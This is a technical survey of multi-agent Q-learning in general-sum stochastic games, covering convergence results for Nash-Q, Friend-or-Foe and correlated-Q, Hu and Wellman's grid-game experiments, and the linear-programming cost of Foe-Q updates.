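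Learning without a selection rule does not solve this problem either. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one with the highest payoffs. In this stag hunt the risk-dominant equilibrium is hare, because stag has the higher expected payoff only if the other agent hunts stag with probability above 3/4.

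Even if the agents share a rule for selecting an equilibrium, their values may keep changing. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) gives an undiscounted game with two states in which value iteration always selects the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The two agents' values alternate forever between (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4).

### Recovering convergence by changing the problem

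Three recent results prove convergence for general-sum games, but each changes the game or the solution that the agents look for.

Adalat and colleagues kept Nash-Q but gave the game a finite horizon of H steps. At the end, each agent receives a single payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on whether it achieved a goal, such as reaching a target without a collision. The state includes the time, so every step has its own Q-values. These converge backwards from the end. The final payoffs are fixed, so the Q-values one step earlier converge to the averages of those payoffs, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. Nash-Q converges in Bowling's three-state game for the same reason.

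A jump in the Nash payoff could still break this chain, so their theorem, from October 2026, requires the selection rule's value to be continuous at each limiting stage game, meaning that small errors in the payoffs cause only small errors in the selected value. This holds if all equilibria of the limiting game have the same payoffs. Under the usual conditions on learning rates, the Q-values then converge with probability 1 to those of an equilibrium, and the most that any agent could gain by deviating goes to zero. The agents' policies may keep switching between equilibria with equal payoffs.

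This condition is weaker than Hu and Wellman's, because it applies only to the limiting games and does not require a global optimum or saddle point. But the designer doesn't know the limiting games in advance. Adalat and colleagues' rule selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff and breaks ties by the higher minimum payoff. The rule is safe in the stag hunt, where the totals are 8 and 6, but not in the two friends' game. There, the concert and the match both have a total of 3 and a minimum of 1, so even a tiny error can change agent 1's value from 2 to 1.

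The policies in the theorem also need not be stationary. In a finite version of the turn-taking game, the agents would choose actions based on the number of steps left, as in the rounds of value iteration above. Storing separate entries for every step makes the tables much larger, and Nash-Q finished only one of the eight test problems within a 96-hour limit. That problem was a repeated stag hunt in which both agents received the same final reward, so it was a common-payoff game and did not test the general-sum case.

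**Risk-averse, boundedly rational agents.** *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, from August 2025, keeps the infinite horizon but replaces the Nash equilibrium. In a two-agent stage game, each agent chooses the strategy π that maximises

min_p [ expected payoff of π against p + D(p, σ) ] − ε ν(π)

where σ is the other agent's actual strategy. The agent guards against other strategies p, but the penalty D makes strategies far from σ count for less. The term εν(π) discourages playing a single action with certainty, which models bounded rationality. At the gate, an agent 2 that is almost indifferent would choose each action about half the time, and a payoff change of 0.02 would shift those probabilities only slightly.

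If D and ν are curved enough, the modified stage game is strongly monotone. It then has exactly one equilibrium, which moves by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the payoffs. Let α measure the strength of this property and L the fastest rate at which D changes with σ. The update is a contraction if

γ (1 + 2L(√|A₁| + √|A₂|)/α) < 1

and the Q-values then converge to the unique equilibrium of the modified stochastic game.

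This condition is very restrictive. If D is zero when p equals σ, its curvature makes it at least α when p and σ put all their weight on different actions. Such strategies are √2 apart, so L is at least α/√2. With two actions per agent, the condition then requires γ to be below 1/5, and more actions lower the limit further. At γ = 0.2, a reward three steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. The theorem also assumes that D satisfies the triangle inequality, which is incompatible with the required curvature, but the proof works without that assumption.

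The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might converge at higher discount factors. Even then, the limit is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The result also covers only two agents that know the transition probabilities.

Höfer and Soner also assume strong monotonicity, but their agents know much less. According to *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026), they proved in 2026 that learners converge in strongly monotone general-sum games with continuous actions when each observes only the state and its own rewards. Strong monotonicity rules out one-shot games with several equilibria, such as the stag hunt.

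In *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, Jeong and Lee (2026) let agent 1, the leader, move first in every state, and agent 2, the follower, respond after seeing the leader's action. The follower picks its best reply to each action, and the leader picks the action with the best result for itself given those replies. Jeong and Lee assume that both agents always have a unique best action, which removes the choice among stage-game equilibria.

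Their proof, from April 2026, also assumes that at the chosen pair of actions, neither agent would lose more than ε if the other switched. At ε = 0 this would be the saddle-point property. After k rounds, the error in the Q-values is at most

6γ^k/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ)

The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second doesn't. In Jeong and Lee's test, which has one state and γ = 0.8, the follower's reward would drop from 0.8 to 0.3 if the leader switched, so ε must be at least 0.5. The second term is then at least 7.5, while no Q-value in the limit exceeds 4.1. The measured error shrank towards zero, so the iteration did much better than the bound guarantees.

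The bound measures the distance to a fixed point with deterministic policies, and some games, such as the turn-taking game, have no such fixed point. In that game only one agent has a choice in each state, so it makes no difference who moves first, and leader-follower iteration goes through the same five-round cycle.

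## What the grid-game and simulation experiments found

Few games meet the conditions of Nash-Q's convergence theorem, so its behaviour in other games has to be studied largely by experiment. Most of these experiments are old and small. Hu and Wellman proposed the algorithm in 1998 and tested it in *Experimental Results on Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2000). Their 2003 journal article reports results from two grid games that later researchers reused.

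### Hu and Wellman's two grid games

Both games take place on a 3-by-3 grid. Two agents start in the bottom corners, and at every step each moves up, down, left or right. If both try to enter the same cell, they bounce back and lose 1 point each. Reaching a goal earns an agent 100 points and ends the game, and if both arrive on the same move, both get 100. The discount factor is 0.99.

In game 1, each agent's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start. Both agents can reach their goals in the minimum four moves without colliding, which is worth 100 × 0.99³ ≈ 97 to each. Their interests clash only when one is ahead. If agent 1 is next to its goal and agent 2 is two moves from its own, agent 1 does best by finishing at once, but agent 2 can score only if agent 1 moves away. No joint action is best for both, so even the true stage games do not all have a global optimum.

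In game 2, the agents share one goal, the top middle cell, and a barrier above each starting cell stops an upward move half the time. The reliable route runs through the bottom middle cell, but only one agent can enter that cell at a time. If agent 2 takes it, agent 2 arrives on the third move, which is worth 98. Agent 1 has to try the barrier and arrives at the same time only if its first attempt succeeds, so it expects 49. When the agents follow this equilibrium from the next step on, the Q-values at the start are:

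| Game 2, start | Left | Up |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47.5, 96 | 98, 49 |
| Up | 49, 98 | 61, 73 |

The agents collide at Right-Left, so each loses a point and is delayed by one step. Agent 2 prefers Left in both rows, and agent 1 prefers Up when agent 2 plays Left, so Up-Left is the only equilibrium of this table. It is not a global optimum, because agent 1 would get 98 at Right-Up. It is not a saddle point either, because agent 2 would drop from 98 to 96 if agent 1 switched to Right.

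Game 2 has two other equilibria. One is the mirror image, in which agent 1 takes the middle. In the other, each agent heads for the middle with probability 0.97. They usually collide several times before one gives way, and the start state has a value of only about 49.4 for each agent. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* notes that none of the three equilibria is a global optimum or a saddle point.

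Hu and Wellman's learners always converged in game 1, where all equilibria lead to the same Q-values. In game 2, where the three equilibria have different Q-values, the learners converged in 79% of runs, according to *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games*.

The payoffs at the start of game 2 suggest why, assuming the estimates for all later positions are already correct. If one agent's estimated value of the start is above about 50.5 and the other's is below it, the stage game has a single equilibrium, in which the first agent takes the middle. The estimates then move further apart, so this remains the only equilibrium. If both estimates are below 50.5, the stage game has three equilibria, and the selection rule determines which one is used. A rule that alternates between equilibria here can make the values oscillate.

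Game 1 has 57 positions in which the agents still have to move, and game 2 has 56, each with at most 16 joint actions. The agents can try every joint action in every position many times, so too little experience is unlikely to explain what the learners did in game 1. The game 1 result is good evidence that Nash-Q can converge when its convergence theorem doesn't apply. The 79% figure comes from one game, one set of rewards and one way of choosing equilibria, so it isn't an estimate of how often Nash-Q converges in general.

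The 2020 paper also tested its own variant, Delayed Nash Q-learning, which converged every time in both games. The variant starts every Q-value at the highest possible return and updates an entry only after the agents have tried that joint action m times, and only if the change would be large enough. Its proof assumes that every stage game has a global optimum or a saddle point, so it can't explain the success in game 2. But averaging over m trials before each update removes much of the noise that could make a learner switch between equilibria.

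### Nash-Q against single-agent Q-learning

Hu and Wellman also found that, with the policies learned by the end of training, pairs of Nash-Q agents were more likely to follow a joint optimal path to their goals than pairs of single-agent Q-learners. When only one agent used Nash-Q, both agents still did better than when neither used it.

In Game 2, a single Nash-Q agent can help its partner. When two single-agent learners train together and both explore, each finds the middle cell free about half the time. A free middle is worth 98 and a collision carries only a small penalty, so both learn to head for the middle. After training they stop exploring and collide there at every step. A Nash-Q agent that has settled on the equilibrium in which it goes up leaves the middle free for its partner, so both can reach the goal.

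This comparison was offline, meaning that rewards earned during training did not count. An agent that learns while it works also has to limit its exploration. Hu and Wellman built an online version of Nash-Q that balances exploring with using what it has learned, and reported better performance.

### Correlated-Q on grid games and soccer

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall reused both grid games in 2003 to test correlated-Q, and added a third modelled on the game of chicken. The mediator in a correlated equilibrium draws joint actions from a distribution σ. No agent gains by playing b_i when told to play a_i if

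Σ σ(a_i, a_−i) Q_i(s, a_i, a_−i) ≥ Σ σ(a_i, a_−i) Q_i(s, b_i, a_−i)

where both sums run over the other agents' actions a_−i. These conditions are linear in σ, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium. Because there are usually many, Greenwald and Hall tried four rules for choosing one. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the agents' payoffs, the egalitarian rule the smallest payoff, and the republican rule the largest. Under the libertarian rule, each agent maximises its own payoff, so the agents may choose different equilibria.

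After training, the agents played for 10,000 moves and started a new game whenever one ended. In the first two games they scored:

| Algorithm | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100, 100 | about 50, 100 |
| Utilitarian correlated-Q | 100, 100 | about 50, 100 |
| Foe-Q | 0, 0 | about 67, 67 |
| Friend-Q | −10,000, −10,000 | −10,000, −10,000 |

The positive scores are averages per game. Friend-Q's agents never finished a game, so their scores are totals.

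Friend-Q lost a point on nearly every move because its agents kept colliding. In game 2, each agent assumes that the other will leave the middle cell free, so both head for it, bounce back, and try the same move again. In game 1, their goals don't conflict at the start, but several joint actions are tied at 97 in each Q-table, and if the agents break the tie differently, they can still end up in the same cell.

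In game 1, Foe-Q's agents neither reached a goal nor collided. Each agent plans for an opponent that only tries to block it, and the safest plan against such an opponent is to stay out of the way. Both agents therefore kept to the corners and scored 0, although each could have scored 100.

The same caution worked better in game 2. An agent that heads for the middle might collide forever with a hostile opponent, so both agents try the barrier. At least one gets through on 3/4 of attempts, so they need 4/3 attempts on average, then two more moves to finish the game. Each agent gets through in time to score in 2/3 of games, which gives its average of 67 points. The Foe-Q agents total 134 points per game, compared with 150 when one agent takes the middle, but they share the points equally.

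In Greenwald and Hall's experiments, the Q-values of every algorithm converged in all three grid games, so convergence alone would not have shown that Friend-Q performed worse than correlated-Q. Single-agent Q-learning scored as well as correlated-Q, which weakens the case against it from Hu and Wellman's comparison. The two studies' results may differ because of the training procedure, since single-agent learners that adapt to each other while playing can settle into different roles.

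Greenwald and Hall's soccer game was played on a field of two rows and four columns, and a goal was worth 100 points to one player and −100 to the other. The game is zero-sum, so the correct values are its minimax values. Foe-Q and all four versions of correlated-Q converged to the same values, with randomised policies in the positions that require them. Q-learning did not converge, and its values changed less over time only because the learning rate was falling.

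Friend-Q converged to a deterministic policy based on the false assumption that the opponent would help. At one position, the player without the ball expected the opponent to hand over the ball or put it in the wrong goal, so its own action seemed unimportant.

### Repeated games and tournaments

In game 2, an equilibrium in stationary policies either favours one agent or wastes moves on collisions. If the agents played many times, they could instead take turns using the middle cell and average 75 points each. A stationary policy can't do this, because every game starts from the same state and the policy has no record of whose turn it is.

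Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, took advantage of this. Their method has the following steps:

1. Solve two zero-sum games to find each agent's minimax value and the strategy with which the other agent can hold it to that value.
2. Solve the two Friend problems, which give the joint plans that are best for agent 1 and best for agent 2.
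3. Search between these two plans for the outcome that gives both agents the same gain over their minimax values. It may require alternating between two joint plans.
4. Make the agreement stable with a threat. If an agent breaks it, the other agent switches to the strategy from step 1.

If the possible gain is close to zero, both agents play their minimax strategies instead. The Friend and Foe values serve here as the limits of a negotiation, although they are poor predictions of the other agent's behavior in a game with mixed interests.

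Munoz de Cote and Littman compared this method with minimax, Friend and correlated-equilibrium value iteration on five grid games. One of these, called chicken, has a shared goal and half-passable walls like game 2. Reaching a goal gave a reward of 100, each move gave −1 (−10 in one game), and the round continued with probability 0.95 after every step. Their method found solutions with a higher total payoff than the competing algorithms. All the methods had the rules of the game in advance, so the results compare value operators, not how well agents learn from experience.

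Other studies judge an algorithm by the reward it collects against different opponents. *Joint Action Learners in Competitive Stochastic Games*, Parashkevov's 2007 undergraduate thesis at Harvard, reports a tournament among algorithms that included Nash-Q, correlated-Q and WoLF-PHC, which adjusts its policy quickly when it is losing and slowly when it is winning. FP-Q, a version of Claus and Boutilier's algorithm, won. It plays a best reply to the other agents' past behaviour and doesn't need to know their rewards or compute an equilibrium.

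FP-Q always plays a deterministic best reply, so it did well only in games with a deterministic equilibrium. In a game like matching pennies, an opponent can predict its moves and exploit them. Parashkevov therefore added random choice to a second version, Smooth FP-Q, which earned the minimax value against optimal opponents in a zero-sum game.

A tournament result depends on which opponents an agent plays. Nash-Q calculates equilibrium payoffs on the assumption that the opponent plays its part in the same equilibrium, but a tournament pairs it with opponents that don't. Parashkevov also proved that an agent that can't see its opponents' rewards isn't guaranteed to learn its own part in an equilibrium, even if all the others already play theirs. As in the turn-taking game, an agent that randomises in equilibrium has to choose probabilities that make the other agent indifferent between its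 actions, and these depend on the other agent's payoffs, which it can't see.

### Friend-Q in common-interest games

Greenwald and Hall's grid games are a poor test of Friend-Q because the agents' interests conflict in some positions. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, Bab and Brafman (2008) tested Friend-Q in games where all agents share one payoff, and Foe-Q in two-agent games where the payoffs have a constant sum. They chose these classes because all equilibria worth learning have the same value, so a researcher can measure how close a learner has come to it.

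Bab and Brafman criticized earlier experiments, which they thought used small, simple games, covered too few algorithms, or did not measure performance during learning. The set-ups also differed too much for readers to compare results across papers. Bab and Brafman built one simulator and ran every algorithm in it.

Friend-Q's convergence theorem specifies only how the Q-values change, not how agents explore or choose between tied joint actions. Bab and Brafman treat both as coordination problems. Exploration is a problem because each agent decides independently and at random when to try something new. If each explores on 10% of moves, two agents both follow the best-known plan on 81% of moves, and five agents all do so on only 59%. On the remaining moves, the team neither carries out the plan nor explores deliberately.

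They compared four versions of Friend-Q, each of which adds something to the one before:

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Uncoordinated | Nothing: each agent explores at random and breaks ties on its own |
| Coordinated | A shared ordering of joint actions, which settles ties |
| Deterministic | Agents explore together at fixed intervals and always pick the joint action they have tried least |
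| Deterministic with eligibility traces | Each reward also updates the states visited earlier, not only the latest one |

The deterministic version follows a schedule. With an exploration rate of 10%, every tenth move is exploratory for the whole team.

Bab and Brafman also tested two algorithms that learn a model of the game's rewards and transitions. OAL is Wang and Sandholm's algorithm for common-payoff games. Rmax assumes that untried joint actions give the maximum reward, so it keeps trying them until it has enough data. They compared Foe-Q with Rmax and WoLF.

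Their design separates the effect of the update rule from the effects of other choices, such as exploration and tie-breaking. In a test of only one version of Friend-Q, the exploration scheme might explain poor results, or a tie-breaking convention that isn't part of the theorem might explain good ones. The same applies to Greenwald and Hall's results in game 1, where a shared ordering of joint actions alone would have stopped the collisions at the start.

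### From one state to 810,000

*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar, 2014) compared Nash-Q and Friend-or-Foe Q-learning with the paper's own algorithm, ON-SGSP, on two games of very different sizes. ON-SGSP is an actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates the values of the agents' current policies and an actor gradually changes those policies. Each agent observes the others' actions and rewards, as in Nash-Q, but never solves a stage game.

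The smaller test had a single state and two Nash equilibria, one deterministic and one randomised. ON-SGSP reached an equilibrium in every run, while Nash-Q and Friend-or-Foe Q-learning failed to do so in a significant number of runs. Prasad and colleagues call the game non-generic, which means that its payoffs contain ties. The following game has the same features:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
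| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Centre | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Down-Right is an equilibrium that gives both agents their highest payoff. In the other equilibrium, agent 1 chooses Up or Centre with equal probability, agent 2 chooses Left or Middle with equal probability, and each agent has an expected payoff of 1/2.

The payoffs of this game are easy to learn but hard to act on. Under Friend-Q, the highest payoff appears in five cells of agent 1's table, and only one of those is in the Down row. If both agents pick at random among their tied cells, they reach Down-Right in one play out of 25 on average. Two Nash-Q agents also fail if they choose different equilibria. For example, if agent 1 plays Down and agent 2 randomises, agent 1 gets nothing. Foe-Q would find the randomised equilibrium, because that equilibrium is a saddle point. Agents that fail in a game like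 this have failed to coordinate, which doesn't contradict Littman's proof that the Q-values converge.

The larger test, which Prasad and colleagues call the stick-together game, had two agents and 810,000 states. They knew of no earlier work on general-sum games with so many states. ON-SGSP again did better than Nash-Q and Friend-Q, and needed about 21 iterations per state, or roughly 17 million in all. If each agent had five moves, every state would have 25 joint actions, so 21 visits would be too few to fill a table over joint actions. The result is therefore evidence about how efficiently the algorithms use experience, but weak evidence about what Nash-Q or Friend-Q would eventually learn.

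Prasad and colleagues prove convergence to stationary equilibria when all agents run ON-SGSP, and they explain why this is compatible with Zinkevich and colleagues' negative result. That result concerns algorithms that derive a policy from Q-values alone. ON-SGSP searches for values and policies together, so it can represent the right action probabilities even when an agent's Q-values are tied.

The proof assumes that play can get from any state to any other, whatever strategies the agents use. The turn-taking game violates this assumption because play never reaches state 2 if agent 1 always keeps. Hu and Wellman's grid games also violate it, because two agents can collide forever. Prasad and colleagues suggest restarting such games in a random state from time to time, which ensures that the agents keep visiting every state.

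### A comparison from 2026

These experiments date from 2000 to 2014, apart from the 2020 test of Delayed Nash Q-learning. Adalat and colleagues ran Nash-Q again in 2026 on eight general-sum games. They compared it with methods including independent Q-learning and independent PPO, which adjusts each agent's policy directly. They also tested methods based on PR2, in which each agent reasons about how the others will respond to its actions.

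Adalat and colleagues fixed the learned policies and measured their exploitability, the most any one agent could gain by deviating, rather than checking whether the Q-values had settled. A Nash equilibrium has an exploitability of 0. By this measure, Friend-Q's endless collisions in game 2 would count as a failure. Losing a point on every move forever has a discounted value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, while trying the barrier has a value of about 49, so either agent could gain about 149 by deviating.

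Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible deviation, which Adalat and colleagues searched for with a limited budget. A low estimate may therefore mean that the search missed a profitable deviation. They also used new games to estimate how often each agent achieved its goal, with confidence intervals.

This comparison includes a Nash-Q result only for the common-payoff stag hunt, so Nash-Q cannot be compared with the newer methods on the harder tests, where the players' interests conflict.

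## The linear program in Foe-Q and its cost

Foe-Q's caution reduced its agents' reward in the grid games, and it also takes computing time. To find the safest strategy in a stage game, an agent has to solve a linear program. Every update changes a stage game, so the agent has to keep solving new ones.

### From the worst case to a linear program

If agent 1 plays the mixed strategy π in state s, its payoff against each foe action b is Σ_a π(a) Q(s,a,b), which is linear in the probabilities π(a). Its worst-case payoff over the foe's actions isn't linear, because the foe's most damaging reply changes with π.

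An extra variable, v, removes the difficulty. It stands for a payoff that agent 1 can guarantee itself:

maximise v, subject to

- Σ_a π(a) Q(s,a,b) ≥ v for every foe action b,
- Σ_a π(a) = 1,
- π(a) ≥ 0 for every action a.

Each constraint of the first kind caps v at agent 1's payoff against one foe action, so together they cap v at the worst-case payoff of π. The largest v that any π allows is the Foe value, and the π that achieves it is the Foe-Q strategy. As in minimax-Q's formula, the foe's randomised replies need no constraints of their own. *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (Martin and Sandholm, 2020) uses the same program.

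In rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the solution is v = 0 with probability 1/3 on each action. In a losing position v is negative, which can cause errors because many solvers assume by default that every variable is at least 0. The programmer can remove that bound on v or add a large enough constant to every entry of the matrix, which raises v by the same constant and leaves the best π unchanged.

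### A program solved by hand

These are agent 1's Q-values in a small stage game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 1 |
| Down | 2 | 3 |

If agent 1 plays Up with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p against Left and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p against Right. The linear program maximises v subject to v ≤ 2 + 2p and v ≤ 3 − 2p. The first bound rises with p and the second falls, so v is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/4, which gives v = 2.5.

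Without randomising, agent 1 can guarantee only 1 with Up or 2 with Down. An agent that used the best single action would value this state at 2 instead of 2.5, and the error, multiplied by γ, would carry over to every Q-value that leads to this state.

The foe has a program of its own, called the dual. It chooses probabilities σ(b) that make agent 1's best payoff, w, as small as possible:

minimise w, subject to Σ_b σ(b) Q(s,a,b) ≤ w for every action a, with σ a probability distribution.

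If the foe plays Left with probability q, agent 1 earns 1 + 3q from Up and 3 − q from Down. Both equal 2.5 at q = 1/2. Agent 1 can guarantee itself 2.5 and the foe can hold it to 2.5, so both solutions are optimal. The agent doesn't have to solve both programs because, as Martin and Sandholm note, solving the first also gives the opponent's strategy in its dual variables, the numbers a solver attaches to the constraints.

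Outside zero-sum games, σ describes only the hypothetical opponent that Foe-Q plans against. When there are several foes, σ is a distribution over their joint actions, and they may need a shared source of randomness to play it. Agent 1's guarantee of v holds whether or not they have one.

### The size of the program, and Friend-Q's maximum

With |A| actions per agent, the program has |A| + 1 variables and one constraint for every joint action of the foes, besides the conditions that make π a probability distribution. Friend-Q only needs the largest entry in the stage game, which takes one pass through |A|^n numbers. With five actions each, and every other agent a foe under Foe-Q, the sizes are:

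| Agents | Foe-Q variables | Foe-Q constraints | Entries Friend-Q scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 125 | 625 |
| 6 | 6 | 3,125 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 6 | 1,953,125 | 9,765,625 |

The coefficients in Foe-Q's constraints are the same entries that Friend-Q scans, so the computation for both grows exponentially with the number of agents, though Foe-Q does more work per entry.

Friend-Q can usually avoid even the scan. An update changes one entry, so an agent that stores the current maximum only has to compare the new entry with it. The agent needs to rescan the stage game only if the update lowers the entry that was the maximum.

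In Littman's general rule, where some agents are friends, the linear program has a variable for each of the friends' joint actions. Six agents with five actions each, in two teams of three, give 126 variables and 125 constraints. The program has 15,625 coefficients, the same as for one agent against five foes, but it is harder to solve because it has many variables as well as many constraints.

### A million steps, a million programs

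Minimax-Q solves one linear program per step. In Littman's soccer game, where each player has five actions, each minimax-Q agent therefore solved a million linear programs during training. Littman called linear programming in the innermost loop "somewhat problematic", because each step takes a lot of computation and learning usually takes many steps.

Minimax-Q did not learn an optimal policy in that game even after solving a million linear programs. Littman froze each trained policy and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it. Because the game is symmetric, an optimal policy should break even against any challenger. The minimax-Q policy trained against a random opponent won 35.0% of its games, and the one trained against another minimax-Q learner won 37.5%. Littman concluded that a million steps against a random opponent had been too few for convergence. The single-agent Q-learning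 policies won no games against their challengers.

Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki (2025) still use the same scheme in *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games*. They train for a million iterations on a version of the soccer game with 760 states, and their algorithm solves a linear program for each player at every iteration, or two million in total. Half of these are redundant in a zero-sum game, because the dual variables of player 1's program already give player 2's strategy. Two Foe-Q agents in a general-sum game can't share the work this way, since each has its own payoffs.

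Neither Littman nor Ishibashi and colleagues report running times. A million programs take about 17 minutes at one millisecond each, or ten seconds at ten microseconds each. A general-purpose solver checks and copies the problem before solving it, and with six variables this can easily take longer than the arithmetic. A short routine written for small matrix games can be much faster.

### Simplex and interior-point methods

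The constraints of a linear program enclose a region with flat sides, and the best value always occurs at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947, starts at a corner and keeps moving along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. In the two-by-two example, the region's upper boundary has corners at p = 0 (v = 2), p = 1/4 (v = 2.5) and p = 1 (v = 1). Starting from "always Down", the method takes one step to p = 1/4 and stops.

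Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that a standard version of the simplex method visits all 2^d corners on some linear programs with d variables. Such cases hardly ever come up in practice, where the number of steps tends to grow roughly in proportion to the number of constraints. A five-by-five stage game is too small for the worst case to matter, because there are at most 252 ways to choose the constraints that meet at a corner.

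Interior-point methods, which became popular after Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 work, move through the inside of the feasible region towards the best corner, solving a system of linear equations at each step. Their worst-case time is polynomial in the size of the program, and in practice they usually need a few dozen steps even for very large programs. But they only approximate the solution, and each step takes more computation than a simplex step, so simplex is generally the better choice for programs as small as those in the soccer game.

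With many foes, a stage game's linear program has thousands of constraints but few variables. Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1984 that, for a fixed number of variables, a linear program can be solved in time proportional to the number of constraints. The constant factor in his method is very large, but having few variables also helps in practice. If the agent has five actions, some set of at most five joint foe actions is enough to determine v. An agent can solve the program with only a few constraints, scan the whole table for the joint foe action that gives the resulting strategy its lowest payoff, add that action's constraint and repeat. The solution is exact when no joint foe action pushes the payoff below v. Each scan takes about as long as Friend-Q's.

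### What the exponent of 9/4 changes

In theory, solving n linear equations in n unknowns takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, which is roughly n^ω for large n, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song gave an interior-point method that solves a linear program with n variables and about as many constraints in close to n^ω time, for the value of ω known at the time, about 2.37.

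OpenAI proved in November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, points out that the many running times stated in terms of ω now have definite values. Cohen, Lee and Song's bound for linear programs also has a term for products of a square matrix with a thin one. With the earlier estimates for such products, the bound falls from about n^2.37 to about n^2.34, and better estimates could bring it down to n^2.25. The new lower bound on ω doesn't prove that linear programs need that much time, because an algorithm that avoids large matrix products might still be faster.

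None of this affects a Foe-Q agent with five actions and one foe. Ordinary multiplication of two 6-by-6 matrices takes 216 multiplications. OpenAI's theorem gives a lower bound of 29 for any method, and reaching it would save a fraction of a microsecond. The known route to 9/4 saves nothing at this size. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit construction that splits large matrices into blocks and applies an identity to the blocks repeatedly, so it saves work only when the matrices are very large. Maier likewise expects no change in practical computing.

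Contests between teams could produce linear programs large enough for the exponent to matter. Ten agents in two teams of five, with five actions each, would give 3,126 variables and 3,125 constraints. But the table for a single state would have almost ten million entries, and the agents would have to try every one of those joint actions many times, so the amount of experience needed would become a problem long before the size of the linear program did.

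### Skipping programs without changing the answer

Foe-Q needs no linear program in a state where only one agent has a choice. The stage game there has a single row or column, so the Foe value is its largest or smallest entry. All of Zinkevich and colleagues' turn-taking games are of this kind. Littman had noted the case of strictly alternating moves, and *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025) extends it to zero-sum games in which one player may move several times in a row. The paper shows that deterministic policies are enough in these games under mild conditions. Its update uses the maximum over the actions of whoever moves next, with the sign reversed if that is the other player. A designer could also treat several consecutive moves as a single action, but three moves with five options each would become 125 actions.

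In games with simultaneous moves, a quick test finds the states where randomising doesn't help. The agent compares the largest payoff it can guarantee with a single action to the smallest payoff the foe can hold it to with a single action. If the two are equal, that number is the Foe value. In the two-by-two example they are 2 and 3, so the agent needs the linear program. In soccer, a player with an open route to the goal has no reason to randomise, and the test could settle many such positions with two passes through 25 entries.

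Stored solutions also let the agent skip some linear programs. Suppose the foe in the two-by-two game has a third action, Wait, against which agent 1 earns 5 with Up and 4 with Down. The strategy (1/4, 3/4) earns 4.25 against Wait, so the foe never uses Wait and the value is still 2.5. If an update lowers the 5 to 3, agent 1's stored strategy still earns 3.75 against Wait, and the foe's stored strategy, an even mix of Left and Right, still holds agent 1 to 2.5. The value is therefore unchanged, and the agent doesn't need to solve the program again. After any update to the entry (a, b), the agent can keep its stored solution if π still earns at least v against b and σ still holds a to at most v. This takes some extra memory, five probabilities per state in the soccer game.

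Storing state values saves the most computation when many updates happen at once. *A Generalized Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar, 2019) describes a version of minimax-Q that updates every Q-table entry in each round and computes the value of a next state for each one. In the paper's largest test, with 50 states and 25 joint actions, that would take 1,250 linear programs per round. An agent that solves each of the 50 stage games once and stores the values would need 50.

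When the agent does need a new solution, it can start from the old one, which is called a warm start and loses no accuracy. The simplex method can begin at the corner that was best before the update, which is often still the best corner or next to it. If the 4 in the example rises to 4.8, the same two constraints still determine the answer, and solving 2 + 2.8p = 3 − 2p gives p ≈ 0.21 and v ≈ 2.58. The solver must accept a starting corner, and interior-point methods gain less from a warm start because they work away from the boundary, where the old solution lies. Littman called iterative methods promising for this purpose because the programs change slowly over time.

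### Solving less often, or needing fewer updates

An agent can also solve a state's program only after every tenth change to its entries. Because the minimax value is a non-expansion, the stored value is then wrong by no more than the largest change in any entry since the last solution. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a target that differs from the old entry by 1, skipping the program after one update adds an error of at most 0.01. The errors are largest early in training, when learning rates are high. They vanish as the rates fall, so the Q-values still converge to the same limit if the agent keeps solving every program. Between solutions, the agent also plays an outdated strategy.

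An agent that knows the transitions and rewards can make more progress with each linear program. Martin and Sandholm describe two planning methods that they use inside their learning algorithm. The first, Shapley's procedure, converges slowly when γ is close to 1. The second, the Hoffman-Karp algorithm from 1966, also solves every stage game, but then fixes the foe's strategies from those solutions and solves the remaining single-agent problem before returning to the stage games. It needs fewer rounds of linear programs, but each round also requires solving a Markov decision process.

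Diddigi and colleagues try to reduce the number of updates by changing the target to

w [ r + γV(s′) ] + (1 − w) V(s)

where a weight w above 1 exaggerates each correction. The error then shrinks by a factor of 1 − w(1 − γ) per round instead of γ. The Q-values converge to different numbers than in minimax-Q, but the state values are the same. They present the value V(s) as an additional program for each update. An agent that stores its state values already has it, so the extra program costs nothing.

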